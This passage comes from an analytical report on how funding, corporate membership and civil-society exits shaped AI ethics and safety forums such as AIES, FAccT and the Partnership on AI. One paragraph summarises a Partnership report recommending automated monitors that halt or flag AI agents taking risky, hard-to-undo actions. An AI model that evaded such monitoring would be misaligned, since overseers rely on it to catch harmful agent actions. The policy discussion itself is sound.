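BERI and FLI were sponsors in January 2019, and submissions under the new call were due on 4 November. The loss of their money could explain the new wording only if at least one of them withdrew, or told the organisers it would, within about nine months. This is possible, since organisers raise money well before a conference. But if either funder was still a sponsor in February 2020, the new description came before that funder left.

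A change of organisers could explain the wording just as well. Chairs from several disciplines design the AIES programme, and the conference replaced all four of them between 2018 and 2019, while its safety sponsors stayed. One of the original four was the philosopher Huw Price, who was also academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The interest in safety continued after he left the role, as Gillian Hadfield, one of the new chairs, was an author of both alignment talks that year.

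The 2019 programme is also evidence against a strong effect of sponsorship, because safety was not the main subject even though there were two safety sponsors. Two talks had "AI alignment" in their titles, while algorithmic fairness had a full session of four talks, and another 15 short presentations covered fairness and explanations. The best student paper prize went to Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini for a study of what happened after researchers publicly named companies whose products gave biased results.

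The new call for papers no longer put value alignment first, but it did not exclude safety-related research. The February 2020 programme, on the conference-management site EasyChair (2020), included a paper on teaching language models social norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic strip for children. The researchers presented their method as a new technique for value alignment. One paper can't show whether the share of safety research rose or fell.

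More recent calls for papers have moved further toward social questions. AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) describes AI as infrastructure that shapes governance, labour, the production of knowledge and social relations. But safety's share of papers at AIES, FAccT and EAAMO combined rose slightly in 2025, according to Silva's counts. If AIES shared in that rise, it accepted relatively more safety work after BERI and FLI had left.

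The three conferences still drifted away from safety relative to the pool, but their sponsorship can't explain that part of the change, because most of the new safety papers appeared at other conferences.

### EAAMO after its foundation funders

EAAMO's sponsors also changed, but its subject stayed the same. AI Matters does not list MacArthur, Sloan or the university network among the sponsors for 2024. That year's conference, in San Luis Potosí, had support from ACM groups, universities, a research journal, and Mexican state and municipal governments, among others. The organisers still asked for work on equity and access for disadvantaged communities, and the best paper that year proposed a statistical test for discrimination.

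A forum can therefore replace its philanthropic funders without moving toward another community. EAAMO is an easier case than AIES, though, because its founders designed it around equity, and most people who submit papers already share that aim. A mixed forum has to attract two communities that can both go elsewhere. It might lose one of them after a small cut in travel money or a sign that the organisers had lost interest.

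### Did funders follow communities that were already apart?

The rival explanation is that funders followed researchers. In this account, safety researchers found AIES less useful than machine-learning conferences or their own workshops, and safety funders then had less reason to pay for it. Foundations concerned with equity likewise supported EAAMO because researchers there were already doing the work the foundations wanted. Grants would still matter, but they would reinforce a separation that started for other reasons.

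This fits the AIES evidence slightly better than the claim that funders caused the change. Fairness research was already prominent while safety funders were sponsors, and the call for papers changed in the year of the last conference they are known to have supported. It also fits Roytburg and Miller's finding, across many venues, that researchers in each field strongly tend to co-author with others in their own field.

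Funders could still have caused the drift through the research they paid for. Suppose safety philanthropists paid for many new research posts, and the people in them sent most of their papers to machine-learning conferences. AIES would then drift toward ethics relative to the pool, even if no funder had tried to change it and none of its sponsors had left.

Funding acknowledgements could show how much philanthropic funding mattered. Many papers name their grants, so someone could record the funders of every safety and ethics paper at AIES since 2018 and of a sample from machine-learning conferences. If philanthropic money drove the drift, safety papers with that support should have moved to other venues earlier or more sharply than safety papers without it. If both groups moved together, the cause probably lay in the venues.

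The organisers' budgets and letters would help to show whether the loss of sponsorship caused the drift or followed from it. A message from BERI or FLI ending its support before the 2019 call went out would suggest that it caused the drift. A note from either funder that its grantees no longer attended, or a fall in safety submissions while both were still sponsors, would suggest that sponsorship ended because safety researchers were already leaving.

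The most convincing test would use a loss of funding unrelated to conferences. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with its Future Fund, which had become a large source of safety grants within a year. A study could compare researchers who lost this money with similar researchers who had other support. AIES received nearly the same number of submissions in 2022 (235) and 2023 (237), so any effect would have to appear in who submitted papers rather than in the total.

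## What did corporate membership and sponsorship change?

Companies pay for much of what the Partnership on AI and FAccT do, but their money doesn't appear to have moved either forum from one research community to the other. It more plausibly favoured guidance and technical fixes, in both fields, that a company can adopt without giving up a product. The evidence is circumstantial. It comes from finished reports, budgets and rules, because people mostly chose the topics and edited the drafts in private.

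### How the Partnership works

The founding companies and Apple initially funded the Partnership with multi-year grants. The founders had promised companies and non-profits equal numbers of board seats, and the bylaws require this, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind take turns filling one seat. Any organisation can apply to become a partner, and the board approves or rejects each application. Corporate partners make an annual charitable contribution.

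Two rules limit what a company gets for its money. Directors approve the overall research strategy, but they don't decide what individual projects conclude. The Partnership also treats "primary corporate funding" as general support, so a company can't reserve it for a particular subject. The word "primary" leaves room for exceptions. DeepMind underwrote a 2020 fellowship on why the technology industry struggles to hire and keep women and people of colour, according to the Partnership on AI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020).

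The Partnership on AI reported that 53% of its revenue in 2025 came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. Its *2024 Annual Report* gives 80% corporate, 14% philanthropic and 6% other. Corporate giving may have fallen, philanthropic giving may have grown, or both may have happened. Accounting could also explain part of the change, since non-profits often record a multi-year grant in full in the year a funder promises it.

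Companies fill half of the board, though by a rough count they make up only 24 of the 141 partners listed for 2025, or about one in six. Jerremy Holland of Apple chairs the board.

Equal seats stop companies from outvoting non-profits, but they don't reserve a place for either research community. The four non-profit directors who joined in 2024 came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria and Brown University. Christina Colclough, a specialist in workers' rights, joined in 2025. None of the five came from a safety organisation. A board could therefore satisfy the bylaws while its non-profit half drifted toward AI ethics.

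### Did the agenda move away from safety?

Safety was a smaller part of the Partnership's work from early on. The founding theme of "Safety-Critical AI" was still among the six "pillars" the Partnership named in the 2020 letter, but the projects featured in the letter are mostly about social effects, including the software courts use to assess defendants, manipulated video, and visas for AI researchers. The Partnership's safety work included SafeLife, a game-like environment its own researchers built to test whether a learning system avoids unwanted side effects.

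Safety became more prominent in 2023, when the Partnership on AI released guidance on deploying foundation models shortly before the Bletchley summit. In the Partnership's *Agents of Change*, chief executive Rebecca Finlay calls the guidance the first such framework to cover both open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. The next year, the Partnership and the software company GitHub brought together more than 50 experts to discuss safeguards for open models. The 2024 annual report has a section on safety, but there the word refers to safety in health care, finance, transport and media.

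The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* features 14 pieces of work, three of which are safety work under another heading. These three are reports on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or changing files. The other 11 deal with labour, AI-generated media, human connection, inclusion, business use and public policy.

The first of the three, the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, recommends automated monitors that watch an agent as it works and stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. An agent needs more monitoring when the stakes are higher, when its actions are harder to undo, and when it has more freedom to choose tools and remember past sessions. An agent that drafts a schedule needs little monitoring, but one that can delete a company's records needs checks before it acts, while it acts and across the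 whole series of steps.

A safety researcher worried about loss of control would also want such monitors, but the report's examples, such as lost money and leaked data, are closer to everyday product failures. This continues the Partnership on AI's older, broad use of "safety". Finlay announced a new steering committee on AI safety to continue the work, and the Partnership put rules for agents first among its six policy priorities for 2026.

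The Partnership's output therefore shows no clear drift in raw terms. It may have drifted toward ethics relative to the research pool, because agents made up about a fifth of the featured work in 2025, while safety's share of the two fields' papers had risen to about half. But papers are only a rough stand-in for the Partnership's own pool, and one year's highlights are a small sample.

### Who belongs, and who writes

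The Partnership on AI's membership is broader than its output. Its 2025 list includes the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI alongside the ACLU and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. The Partnership announced that its new members that year included Concordia AI, which works on AI safety from Beijing and Singapore, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. The Future of Life Institute is on the 2019 and 2025 lists but not the 2024 one, so its membership may not have been continuous.

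Partners also don't always take part in drafting. The agent-monitoring report has 13 named authors. Three work for the Partnership and three for companies (OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns). The rest come from universities, research institutes and policy groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation. No author comes from the Future of Life Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

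Corporate members may have attracted safety researchers. When the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk, became a partner, its director Nick Bostrom welcomed the chance to expand "industry and nonprofit collaborations on AI safety". Its researchers had already written papers with DeepMind. A forum without companies would have offered such groups less, because the companies had the systems these groups wanted to make safe.

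### Influence without orders

The charge of corporate capture is that company money or membership steers what a forum studies or concludes. There is no evidence that sponsors told the Partnership's staff what to write, but companies could narrow a forum's work in at least four ways without giving orders.

Corporate membership can weaken recommendations that are drafted by consensus. Suppose ten organisations must all accept a recommendation, and each is 90% likely to accept a strong version. If they decide independently, all ten will accept it about 35% of the time. If each is 99% likely to accept a mild version, all ten will accept that about 90% of the time. Experienced drafters will start with the mild version, so no company ever has to object. Non-profits can block proposals too, but a red line (a use or capability that should be banned outright) usually hurts companies more than anyone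 else. Drafters are therefore likely to drop red lines early, a problem that came up when Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020.

Voluntary frameworks create similar pressure even where nobody has a veto. Eighteen organisations submitted case studies as supporters of the Partnership's framework on synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered). The Partnership needed developers and platforms to sign up, or the framework would have had little effect on practice. Companies can sign advice to label such media much more easily than a limit on which tools they may release.

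The choice of topics is a second route for corporate influence. Directors can't rewrite a project's findings, but they approve the strategy that determines which projects exist. The 2019 report on criminal justice bluntly called for minimum requirements before courts continued to use risk-assessment software. However, the Partnership's largest corporate members were not known for selling that software, and they stood to gain from the Partnership's visa recommendations, which would have made it easier to hire researchers from abroad. Both projects were worth doing, but an equally blunt demand about a product that the main funders sell would be a harder test of independence.

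The Partnership on AI also needs companies to keep paying. It spent about $8.0 million in 2023 and took in about $6.5 million, according to its *Form 990* (2026), the tax return for 2024. Income recovered to $9.0 million in 2024. If 80% of that came from companies, they contributed about $7.2 million, enough to cover 86% of the year's spending. The ban on earmarking doesn't remove this dependence, because companies can still stop giving, as staff would know without being warned.

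Philanthropic funders can also stop giving, so a mixture of corporate and philanthropic money is safer than reliance on either. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from the foundation coalition Humanity AI, about 6% of what the Partnership spent in 2024. The agent-monitoring work also began with a grant, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

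Finally, companies control much of the information. Adobe, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each supplied a case study of how they applied the synthetic media framework. The Partnership made these studies a condition of support, so the public learned things it might not have otherwise. But a company describing its own practice can leave out its worst failure, and the non-profits involved have few ways to find out.

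### The charge against FAccT

FAccT was never meant to be a mixed forum, but its members have argued about corporate money in unusual detail. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) accuses the conference of being captured and its sponsors of ethics washing, which means using ethical talk or membership to avoid binding rules. The two charges need different evidence because either could be true without the other. A company could improve its reputation through ethics washing at a conference it never influenced, or it could capture a conference by discouraging a line of research and never mention the conference in public.

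Young and colleagues focus their argument on FAccT's published proceedings, where company-funded studies and harsh criticism of companies appear in the same volume after the same review. They say this manufactures an appearance of consensus. Scholars who review papers or publish critiques at FAccT add to the authority of the whole volume, including studies they would never endorse.

Their main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how closely they resemble an employer's successful staff. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited the software. Pymetrics gave them funding and access to its source code, and they accepted limits on what they would examine. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

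The audit applied the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, under which a hiring process has an adverse impact if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. A system that selects 50% of men passes if it selects at least 40% of women. Pymetrics passed, but Young and colleagues object that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness and didn't engage with the power imbalance between employers and applicants. Reviewers read the audit paper without the authors' names, so they may not have known who had paid for it, although the published version disclosed the funding.

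This case shows why control of information matters. Outsiders needed the company's consent to examine the code, and the company might have refused an unrestricted audit. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. Their suspicion is reasonable but untested, and they accept that an independent audit might have reached the same result.

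They are less convincing on how Pymetrics used the paper. They write that the company exploited the paper's acceptance at FAccT to advertise the product as "independently audited". But the company post they cite is dated May 2020, the year before the conference. It shows Pymetrics using the audit, which it could have done without FAccT.

The wider argument comes from medicine, where reviews have found that company-funded clinical trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, even when the methods are sound, because companies can choose which results to publish and how to interpret them. Tobacco companies paid for research into heredity and cancer, which could be good science and still draw attention away from smoking. Similarly, a technology company might gladly support work on measuring bias in hiring software but have no interest in whether employers should use it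 at all.

The analogy with medical research makes corporate capture at FAccT plausible, but it is no substitute for comparing many FAccT papers. Medical researchers compared many trials with and without company funding, whereas Young and colleagues examine one paper closely. Since 2022 FAccT has asked for more detailed funding disclosures, so researchers could now check whether company-funded papers are less likely to recommend bans or criticise a funder's products.

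In a better-known case, Google, according to Young and colleagues, tried to censor *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that some of its own researchers had co-written on the risks of large language models. FAccT published the paper in 2021, so Google's power over its employees evidently did not extend to the conference's choice of papers.

Young and colleagues propose three remedies. They want a register of research funding for the whole field, organised by laboratory, department and university, because individual researchers often can't tell where their salaries come from. They also want many more advocates and activists at the conference, perhaps a majority, and suggest paid focus groups to find out what would make the conference useful to them. Lastly, they want open conflict in the programme, with explicit debates and critical workshops in the main sessions. They take this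 approach from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe. It could also help a forum whose two communities keep to parallel sessions.

### What the sponsors pay for

The second remedy costs money, which is the best argument for keeping sponsors. FAccT's executive committee commissioned a review to consider options that included taking money only from foundations. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, reported that sponsors gave the 2022 conference $365,000, covering nearly half of its costs. Companies gave 71% of the sponsorship and philanthropic foundations gave the rest.

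The same conference spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants and $80,000 on a diversity programme and a community keynote, which together equalled about three-quarters of the sponsorship. Registration fees brought in only $187,000, so the organisers would have had to nearly triple that revenue to replace the sponsors' money. Students and civil-society staff would have found the higher fees hardest to pay. Some of the money went to comforts such as catering, which cost $130,000.

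Barocas and Hildebrandt estimate that fees would have fallen almost $200,000 short of paying for even a bare conference. The shortfall should be about $150,000, because the costs they list for the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM fee add up to $336,500, not the $386,500 they state. A one-time ACM grant of $223,000 would have covered the shortfall that year, but the grant was about to expire.

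They also question whether foundation money is any cleaner. Many foundations hold fortunes made in the technology industry and invest in the companies that critics want to avoid. A conference that could have asked a company for money may also, by winning a foundation grant, deprive a civil-society organisation that has no other source of funding.

Still, they worry that sponsors might distort the research agenda, damage the integrity of the results, gain undeserved legitimacy, put off potential participants, get an advantage in recruiting, or become so important that organisers can't refuse their demands. FAccT had shown that it could refuse at least some sponsors when its steering committee rejected Google and Meta in 2022. But the committee accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. This fits the reviewers' concern that votes on sponsors punish whichever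 company has had a recent scandal.

Sponsorship amounts were also a poor measure of companies' influence. Microsoft gave $5,000, or 1.4% of the sponsorship, but seven of the 72 steering committee members had ties to it. In total, 18 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, and the review lists him as having a conflict of interest. Sponsorship rules could not remove this kind of influence, so the review also recommended limiting how many committee members could come from one organisation.

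Since then the conference has adopted some of the review's proposals on money and left out others, as FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* shows:

| Proposal in the 2023 review | Current policy |
|---|---|
| State that accepting money is not an endorsement of the sponsor | Included |
| Publish the budget online, with the amount from each sponsor | Organisers share the budget at the conference's town hall meeting and on its Slack channel |
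| Take no more than 20% of sponsorship from one sponsor | No cap |
| Set quotas for each sector, ideally with less than half from industry | No quotas |

The policy gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers, prizes or committees. All contributions go into a general fund, and two objections from the steering committee force a vote on a sponsor. These rules protect well against direct interference but less well against dependence on sponsors, which the cap and the quotas would have addressed. The cap would have mattered in 2022, when four sponsors each gave slightly more than a fifth of the total.

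AIES, the mixed forum closest to FAccT, may have had weaker protection against sponsors' influence. Barocas and Hildebrandt looked for an AIES sponsorship policy in 2023 and found none, though its 2025 sponsorship packages offered sponsors no say over the programme.

### Ethics, safety or the cheapest option?

Companies' spending doesn't consistently favor one community, as it should if they simply preferred one. DeepMind helped pay for FAccT and a diversity fellowship at the Partnership, and it sponsored AIES in years when safety non-profits did too. OpenAI and Microsoft employees helped write the Partnership's report on monitoring agents. Companies have reasons to support both fields, because discriminatory products and uncontrollable ones can both lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

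The evidence better fits the idea that corporate money favours work that burdens companies least. If so, companies would welcome ethics work on documentation, consultation and labelling, and safety work on testing and monitoring. They would be much less keen on bans, outside access to their data, or a halt to the development of more powerful models. Most of the Partnership's recent output is the kind of work companies would welcome. Companies can follow its guidance on inclusion, disclosure or agent monitoring and still sell the same products.

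There are exceptions. The Partnership itself says that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, so following the advice costs money. The Partnership also lists its work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among its 2025 achievements, and that code supports a binding law. This counts against the simplest ethics-washing charge, that companies join such bodies to keep binding rules away. A critic could reply that a company facing an unavoidable law would want to help write the details.

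Modest recommendations also don't prove corporate influence, because a body with 141 partners would struggle to agree on a ban even if none of them were companies. Its civil-society members disagree about red lines, and safety and ethics groups would rarely choose the same ones. Stix and Maas's model of agreement without shared fundamentals implies the same.

The Partnership's finances can help show whether its work was narrowed by dependence on companies or by the breadth of its membership. Companies' share of its revenue has fallen from 80% to 53%. If dependence was the cause and the fall lasts, the Partnership will probably take up more topics that its corporate partners would rather avoid over the next few years. If its recommendations stay as mild as before, the breadth of its membership is the more likely cause.

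## Why did civil-society groups leave, and what did their exits change?

Access Now, a digital-rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 because it saw no change in the member companies and could not get support for a ban on facial recognition. Three other well-known rights groups later disappeared from the Partnership's membership lists, apparently without a public explanation. The Partnership probably lost some of its most forceful supporters of red lines. But other non-profits did not leave in large numbers, and there is no sign that the four departures moved the Partnership toward AI safety.

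### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now had joined the Partnership on AI about a year earlier. In its announcement, it said it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and warned that ethical principles were only a first step toward binding safeguards. The Partnership said in *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* that it chose Access Now and eight other new members for their ability to advance research collaborations and help develop best practices. Best practices are voluntary, and the Partnership had no power to provide the kind of enforcement Access Now hoped for.

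In its resignation letter of 13 October 2020, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". The complaint was about influence rather than the number of members, since Access Now said the Partnership had not got companies to consult civil society regularly. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the Partnership had more than 100 members at the time, over half of them non-profits or rights groups. But counting non-profits exaggerates how many advocates there were. The Partnership's later lists put OpenAI under civil society, along with a foundation set up by the software industry's trade association.

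Access Now also said that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes. Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that its programmes had been running for only two years and that changing industry practice took time. She told VentureBeat that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes, and that the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced several companies. She declined to name those companies, so outsiders could not check the claim about fairness.

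Better evidence came after Access Now left. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) describes how DeepMind worked with the Partnership to improve conditions for the people who label training data, and quotes a DeepMind manager confirming this. Access Now's judgement was reasonable in 2020, though perhaps premature. But better treatment of data workers would not have satisfied Access Now, which had joined to restrict surveillance.

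The disagreement over red lines was harder to resolve. Access Now wanted human-rights impact assessments and red lines "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". A risk-based approach applies stricter rules to more dangerous uses, and a sandbox lets companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Either could allow facial recognition under certain conditions, but Access Now wanted governments to ban it outright, along with other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

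Facial recognition tested the Partnership's independence because two of its founders, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact. Taking no position may have been a sincere judgement, a way to avoid offending funders, or both. Access Now blamed "radically differing views between stakeholders" and did not allege that a company had blocked anything.

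In June 2020, during mass protests against racism and police violence, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to facial recognition sales to American police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had also led or supported campaigns for bans, and their membership in the Partnership evidently didn't stop them. Access Now could also have campaigned as a member, but at a time when more governments were considering bans, it decided to put its efforts where it expected them to have more effect.

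The letter records a conflict between rights advocates and companies. It doesn't mention AI safety research, existential risk or competition for attention between present and future harms, so it isn't evidence that safety researchers drove ethics groups out.

### Who else left?

The Partnership on AI named 17 non-profit partners in May 2017, including three that already belonged. All 17 except EFF, Human Rights Watch and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute are on the 2025 list.

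Companies left at a higher rate than non-profits. The Partnership kept 60% of its early companies, compared with 82% of its early non-profits. Eight companies joined in the same May 2017 announcement, bringing the number of corporate partners to 15. Only Intel and Sony remain from those eight, while all seven founding companies (counting Apple, and Facebook under its new name, Meta) are still on the 2025 list. Baidu, which joined in 2018, also withdrew, citing high membership fees and its own finances, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*. Some non-profits probably left for similarly ordinary reasons.

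EFF and Human Rights Watch were still members in October 2020, as was Amnesty International, which had joined after 2017. None of the three appears in the Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). An undated list on the Partnership's old website includes EFF but not Human Rights Watch or Amnesty, which may mean that EFF left after the other two. The list probably dates from after Access Now's resignation, because it has all eight organisations that joined with Access Now but not Access Now itself. But it also omits Google and Facebook, which had not left, so a missing name is only weak evidence that an organisation had left.

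Neither EFF nor Human Rights Watch appears to have published a reason for leaving. EFF had publicly explained its earlier departure from the Global Network Initiative, a body for companies and rights groups concerned with free expression and privacy. It said that government secrecy kept the corporate members from speaking freely, and that it could no longer put its name to joint statements. Since EFF seems to have given no such explanation this time, it seems more likely to have quietly let its membership lapse than to have left in protest, though it may have raised objections in private.

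The Partnership may also have prompted some members to reconsider their membership when, in 2021, it revised how partners could take part to define its relationship with them more clearly. Groups that had stopped attending meetings would have found this an easy time to leave. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) counts 95 partners, down from more than 100 in October 2020.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but it was already missing from the report published in March, so the closure alone doesn't explain its absence. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds since 2020, and it may have given up outside commitments as it shrank, well before it closed. The losses came from both communities. The institute had the clearest focus on existential risk of the 17, while EFF and Human Rights Watch work on present harms.

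The eight organisations that joined the Partnership at the same time as Access Now are all still on the 2025 list. They include the Center for Data Innovation, which wants policy to get the most benefit from data-driven technology, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which has criticised the use of machine learning in criminal justice. Access Now's resignation did not persuade even this rights group to leave.

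### Leave, or stay and argue?

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and push for change, which he called voice. Exit makes more sense when members have somewhere better to go and little hope of being heard. Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, delays exit, giving voice more time to work. A threat to leave can also strengthen a member's voice, but only if losing that member would hurt the organisation.

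Hirschman noticed that when exit is easy, the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave. They are also the ones who complained most effectively, so the organisation then faces less pressure to improve. By this reasoning, the loss of Access Now mattered more to the Partnership than losing one member in a hundred normally would.

Privacy groups had faced the same choice five years earlier. In February 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, invited companies and advocates to write a voluntary code for the commercial use of facial recognition. After 16 months, nine advocates walked out together, including representatives of EFF, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They gave their reasons in EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015).

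The dispute was about consent, which the advocates wanted companies to get before using facial recognition on anyone. They tried to get agreement on an extreme case, in which a company tracks someone who has never heard of it along a public street and identifies them by name. Industry representatives would not accept that consent was necessary even then. EFF pointed out that Europe, Illinois and Texas already required consent for commercial systems.

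Trade associations may have taken a harder line than their members needed. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University and one of the nine, said that most leading companies already turned on facial recognition only if customers opted in. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he accused the associations of protecting privacy less than the companies they represented did. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA*, Grant (2015) saw a more basic flaw in the talks because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might limit their business. The same problem affects any voluntary forum, including the Partnership.

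The walkout was embarrassing, but the talks continued. An NTIA spokeswoman said the talks had made progress and would go on, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates pull out of U.S. facial recognition discussions*. An industry group quoted in AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) still expected consensus on transparency, notice and data security. In June 2016, the remaining participants finished a set of voluntary recommendations that did not require consent. By leaving, the advocates kept their names off a code they thought weak, but they also gave up the chance to improve it. The Illinois law had more effect, and Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it.

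The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology walked out of the NTIA talks but have stayed in the Partnership. One likely reason is that staying in the Partnership requires less public agreement. The NTIA talks were meant to produce a single code that participants agreed to. In the Partnership, staff write the policy papers and rarely reveal which members contributed, so a member can stay without openly endorsing each recommendation. Critics can still say that the member's presence gives the Partnership credibility.

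### The European Union's expert group

In the European Union, critics of a similar forum mostly stayed and argued. The European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. They included Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work. The group's first task was to write ethics guidelines.

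Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described the dispute in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft red lines. Their proposals covered lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, the group's chair asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and industry representatives and others then insisted on dropping the term "red lines". The published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the process ethics washing, although he also thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

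This is one side's account, and Metzinger was defending his own draft, but the texts do show how the treatment of long-term risks changed. The December 2018 draft gave self-improving general AI and artificial consciousness as examples of events that were very unlikely but could do great harm. The final version of April 2019 kept a short passage on longer-term concerns but moved the examples to a footnote, which added that many people considered them unrealistic.

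Metzinger's list of red lines included citizen scoring, a typical concern of AI ethics, and uncontrollable systems, a typical concern of AI safety. The group softened both red lines. Neither community gained at the other's expense, so anyone looking only at which community won would miss this change.

Metzinger stayed until the group's term ended in 2020, and Hidvegi was still a member when Access Now joined the Partnership. Staying may have been worthwhile. In June 2019, the group recommended that the EU ban mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring. The group can't take all the credit, because many others had campaigned for that ban. But its members were advising an institution that could propose binding law, a reason to stay that Access Now did not have in the Partnership.

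### Can one exit set off others?

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) how a neighbourhood can become segregated even if many of its residents would accept a mixed one. Each household that leaves changes the mix for those who remain, which may push out the next. Schelling called this tipping, and a mixed forum could in theory tip in the same way.

In a hypothetical forum of 100 people, 40 belong to a minority and the other 60 always stay. Each minority member leaves if the minority's share of the forum falls below a personal minimum. These minimums are evenly spaced, with one person's at 11%, the next at 12%, and so on up to 50%.

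| Round | Minority members | People in the forum | Minority's share | Number who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 40.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 33.3% | 7 |
| 3 | 23 | 83 | 27.7% | 6 |
| 4 | 17 | 77 | 22.1% | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 72 | 16.7% | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 66 | 9.1% | 6 |

Only ten people were unhappy at the beginning, but the whole minority was gone after six rounds. If every minimum were ten points lower, ranging from 1% to 40%, the minority's 40% share would be enough for everyone and nobody would leave.

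The second forum is still vulnerable, depending on who leaves first for an unrelated reason, such as a new job. If the ten people with the highest minimums go, 30 remain out of 90, a share of 33.3%. None of them needs more than 30%, so the departures stop. But if the ten with the lowest minimums go, the remaining 30 have minimums from 11% to 40%, as in round 2 of the table, and everyone leaves.

Hirschman worried especially about losing the most demanding members, because they put pressure on the organisation. In the tipping example, a forum is harmed most by losing members who don't mind being outnumbered. Researchers who work happily with the other community may be such members, and a forum could lose them through a change of job or a cut in travel money without noticing the danger.

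No real forum clearly fits the tipping model. The nine advocates left the NTIA talks together after losing an argument, not one by one as their numbers fell. Critics in the EU group mostly stayed. After Access Now resigned from the Partnership, the share of non-profits rose from 56% (53 of 95 partners) in 2021 to 62% (74 of 119) in 2023, although the two reports behind these figures sort organisations slightly differently. Total membership grew to 128 in 2024, according to the Partnership on AI, and its *Our Partners* now lists 142.

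A smaller cascade may have occurred among rights groups that wanted bans. Access Now left first, and EFF, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty had left by early 2024. If each group cared about having allies on red lines rather than the overall number of non-profits, every departure would have made staying less attractive. But the ACLU also campaigned for bans, and it stayed. Finding out when the three later groups left, and asking each whether Access Now's decision affected theirs, would help settle the question.

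A conference could tip more easily than a membership body, because researchers can stop attending without resigning or explaining why. Safety researchers at AIES are the obvious group to study. If AIES tipped, safety researchers who had published there before should have become less likely to return as safety's share of the programme fell, even if their other options had not changed.

### What did the Partnership lose?

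The Partnership on AI had already avoided taking a position on facial recognition while all four rights groups were members, so their exits can't explain why it did. Corporate influence or the difficulty of getting so many members to agree is a more likely explanation. The exits may have made it easier to keep avoiding the subject. None of the 14 pieces of work that the Partnership featured in 2025 is mainly about facial recognition.

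Critics of the industry also kept roles in the Partnership. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU served on its steering committee for safety-critical AI before she joined the board in 2024. That year, its new committee on philanthropy included people from the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute. These roles let civil-society groups voice their views, but they don't show that companies listened.

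The exits may have mattered more for the Partnership on AI's claim to speak for others. The Partnership says its chief executive attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023 "to represent civil society", while Amnesty International's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) urged the organisers not to be led by speculation about "existential threats". Governments that invite one body to represent a whole sector may not notice which groups have left that body.

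## Did publishing incentives send researchers to different venues?

Career incentives to publish in other computer science venues probably kept much new safety research away from AIES, but there is little sign they drove out researchers who were already there. Safety was a similarly small part of the AIES programme in 2018 and 2025, while safety research grew very quickly at other conferences. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern, because nobody appears to have surveyed safety researchers about how they choose a venue.

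### What is a paper worth to its author?

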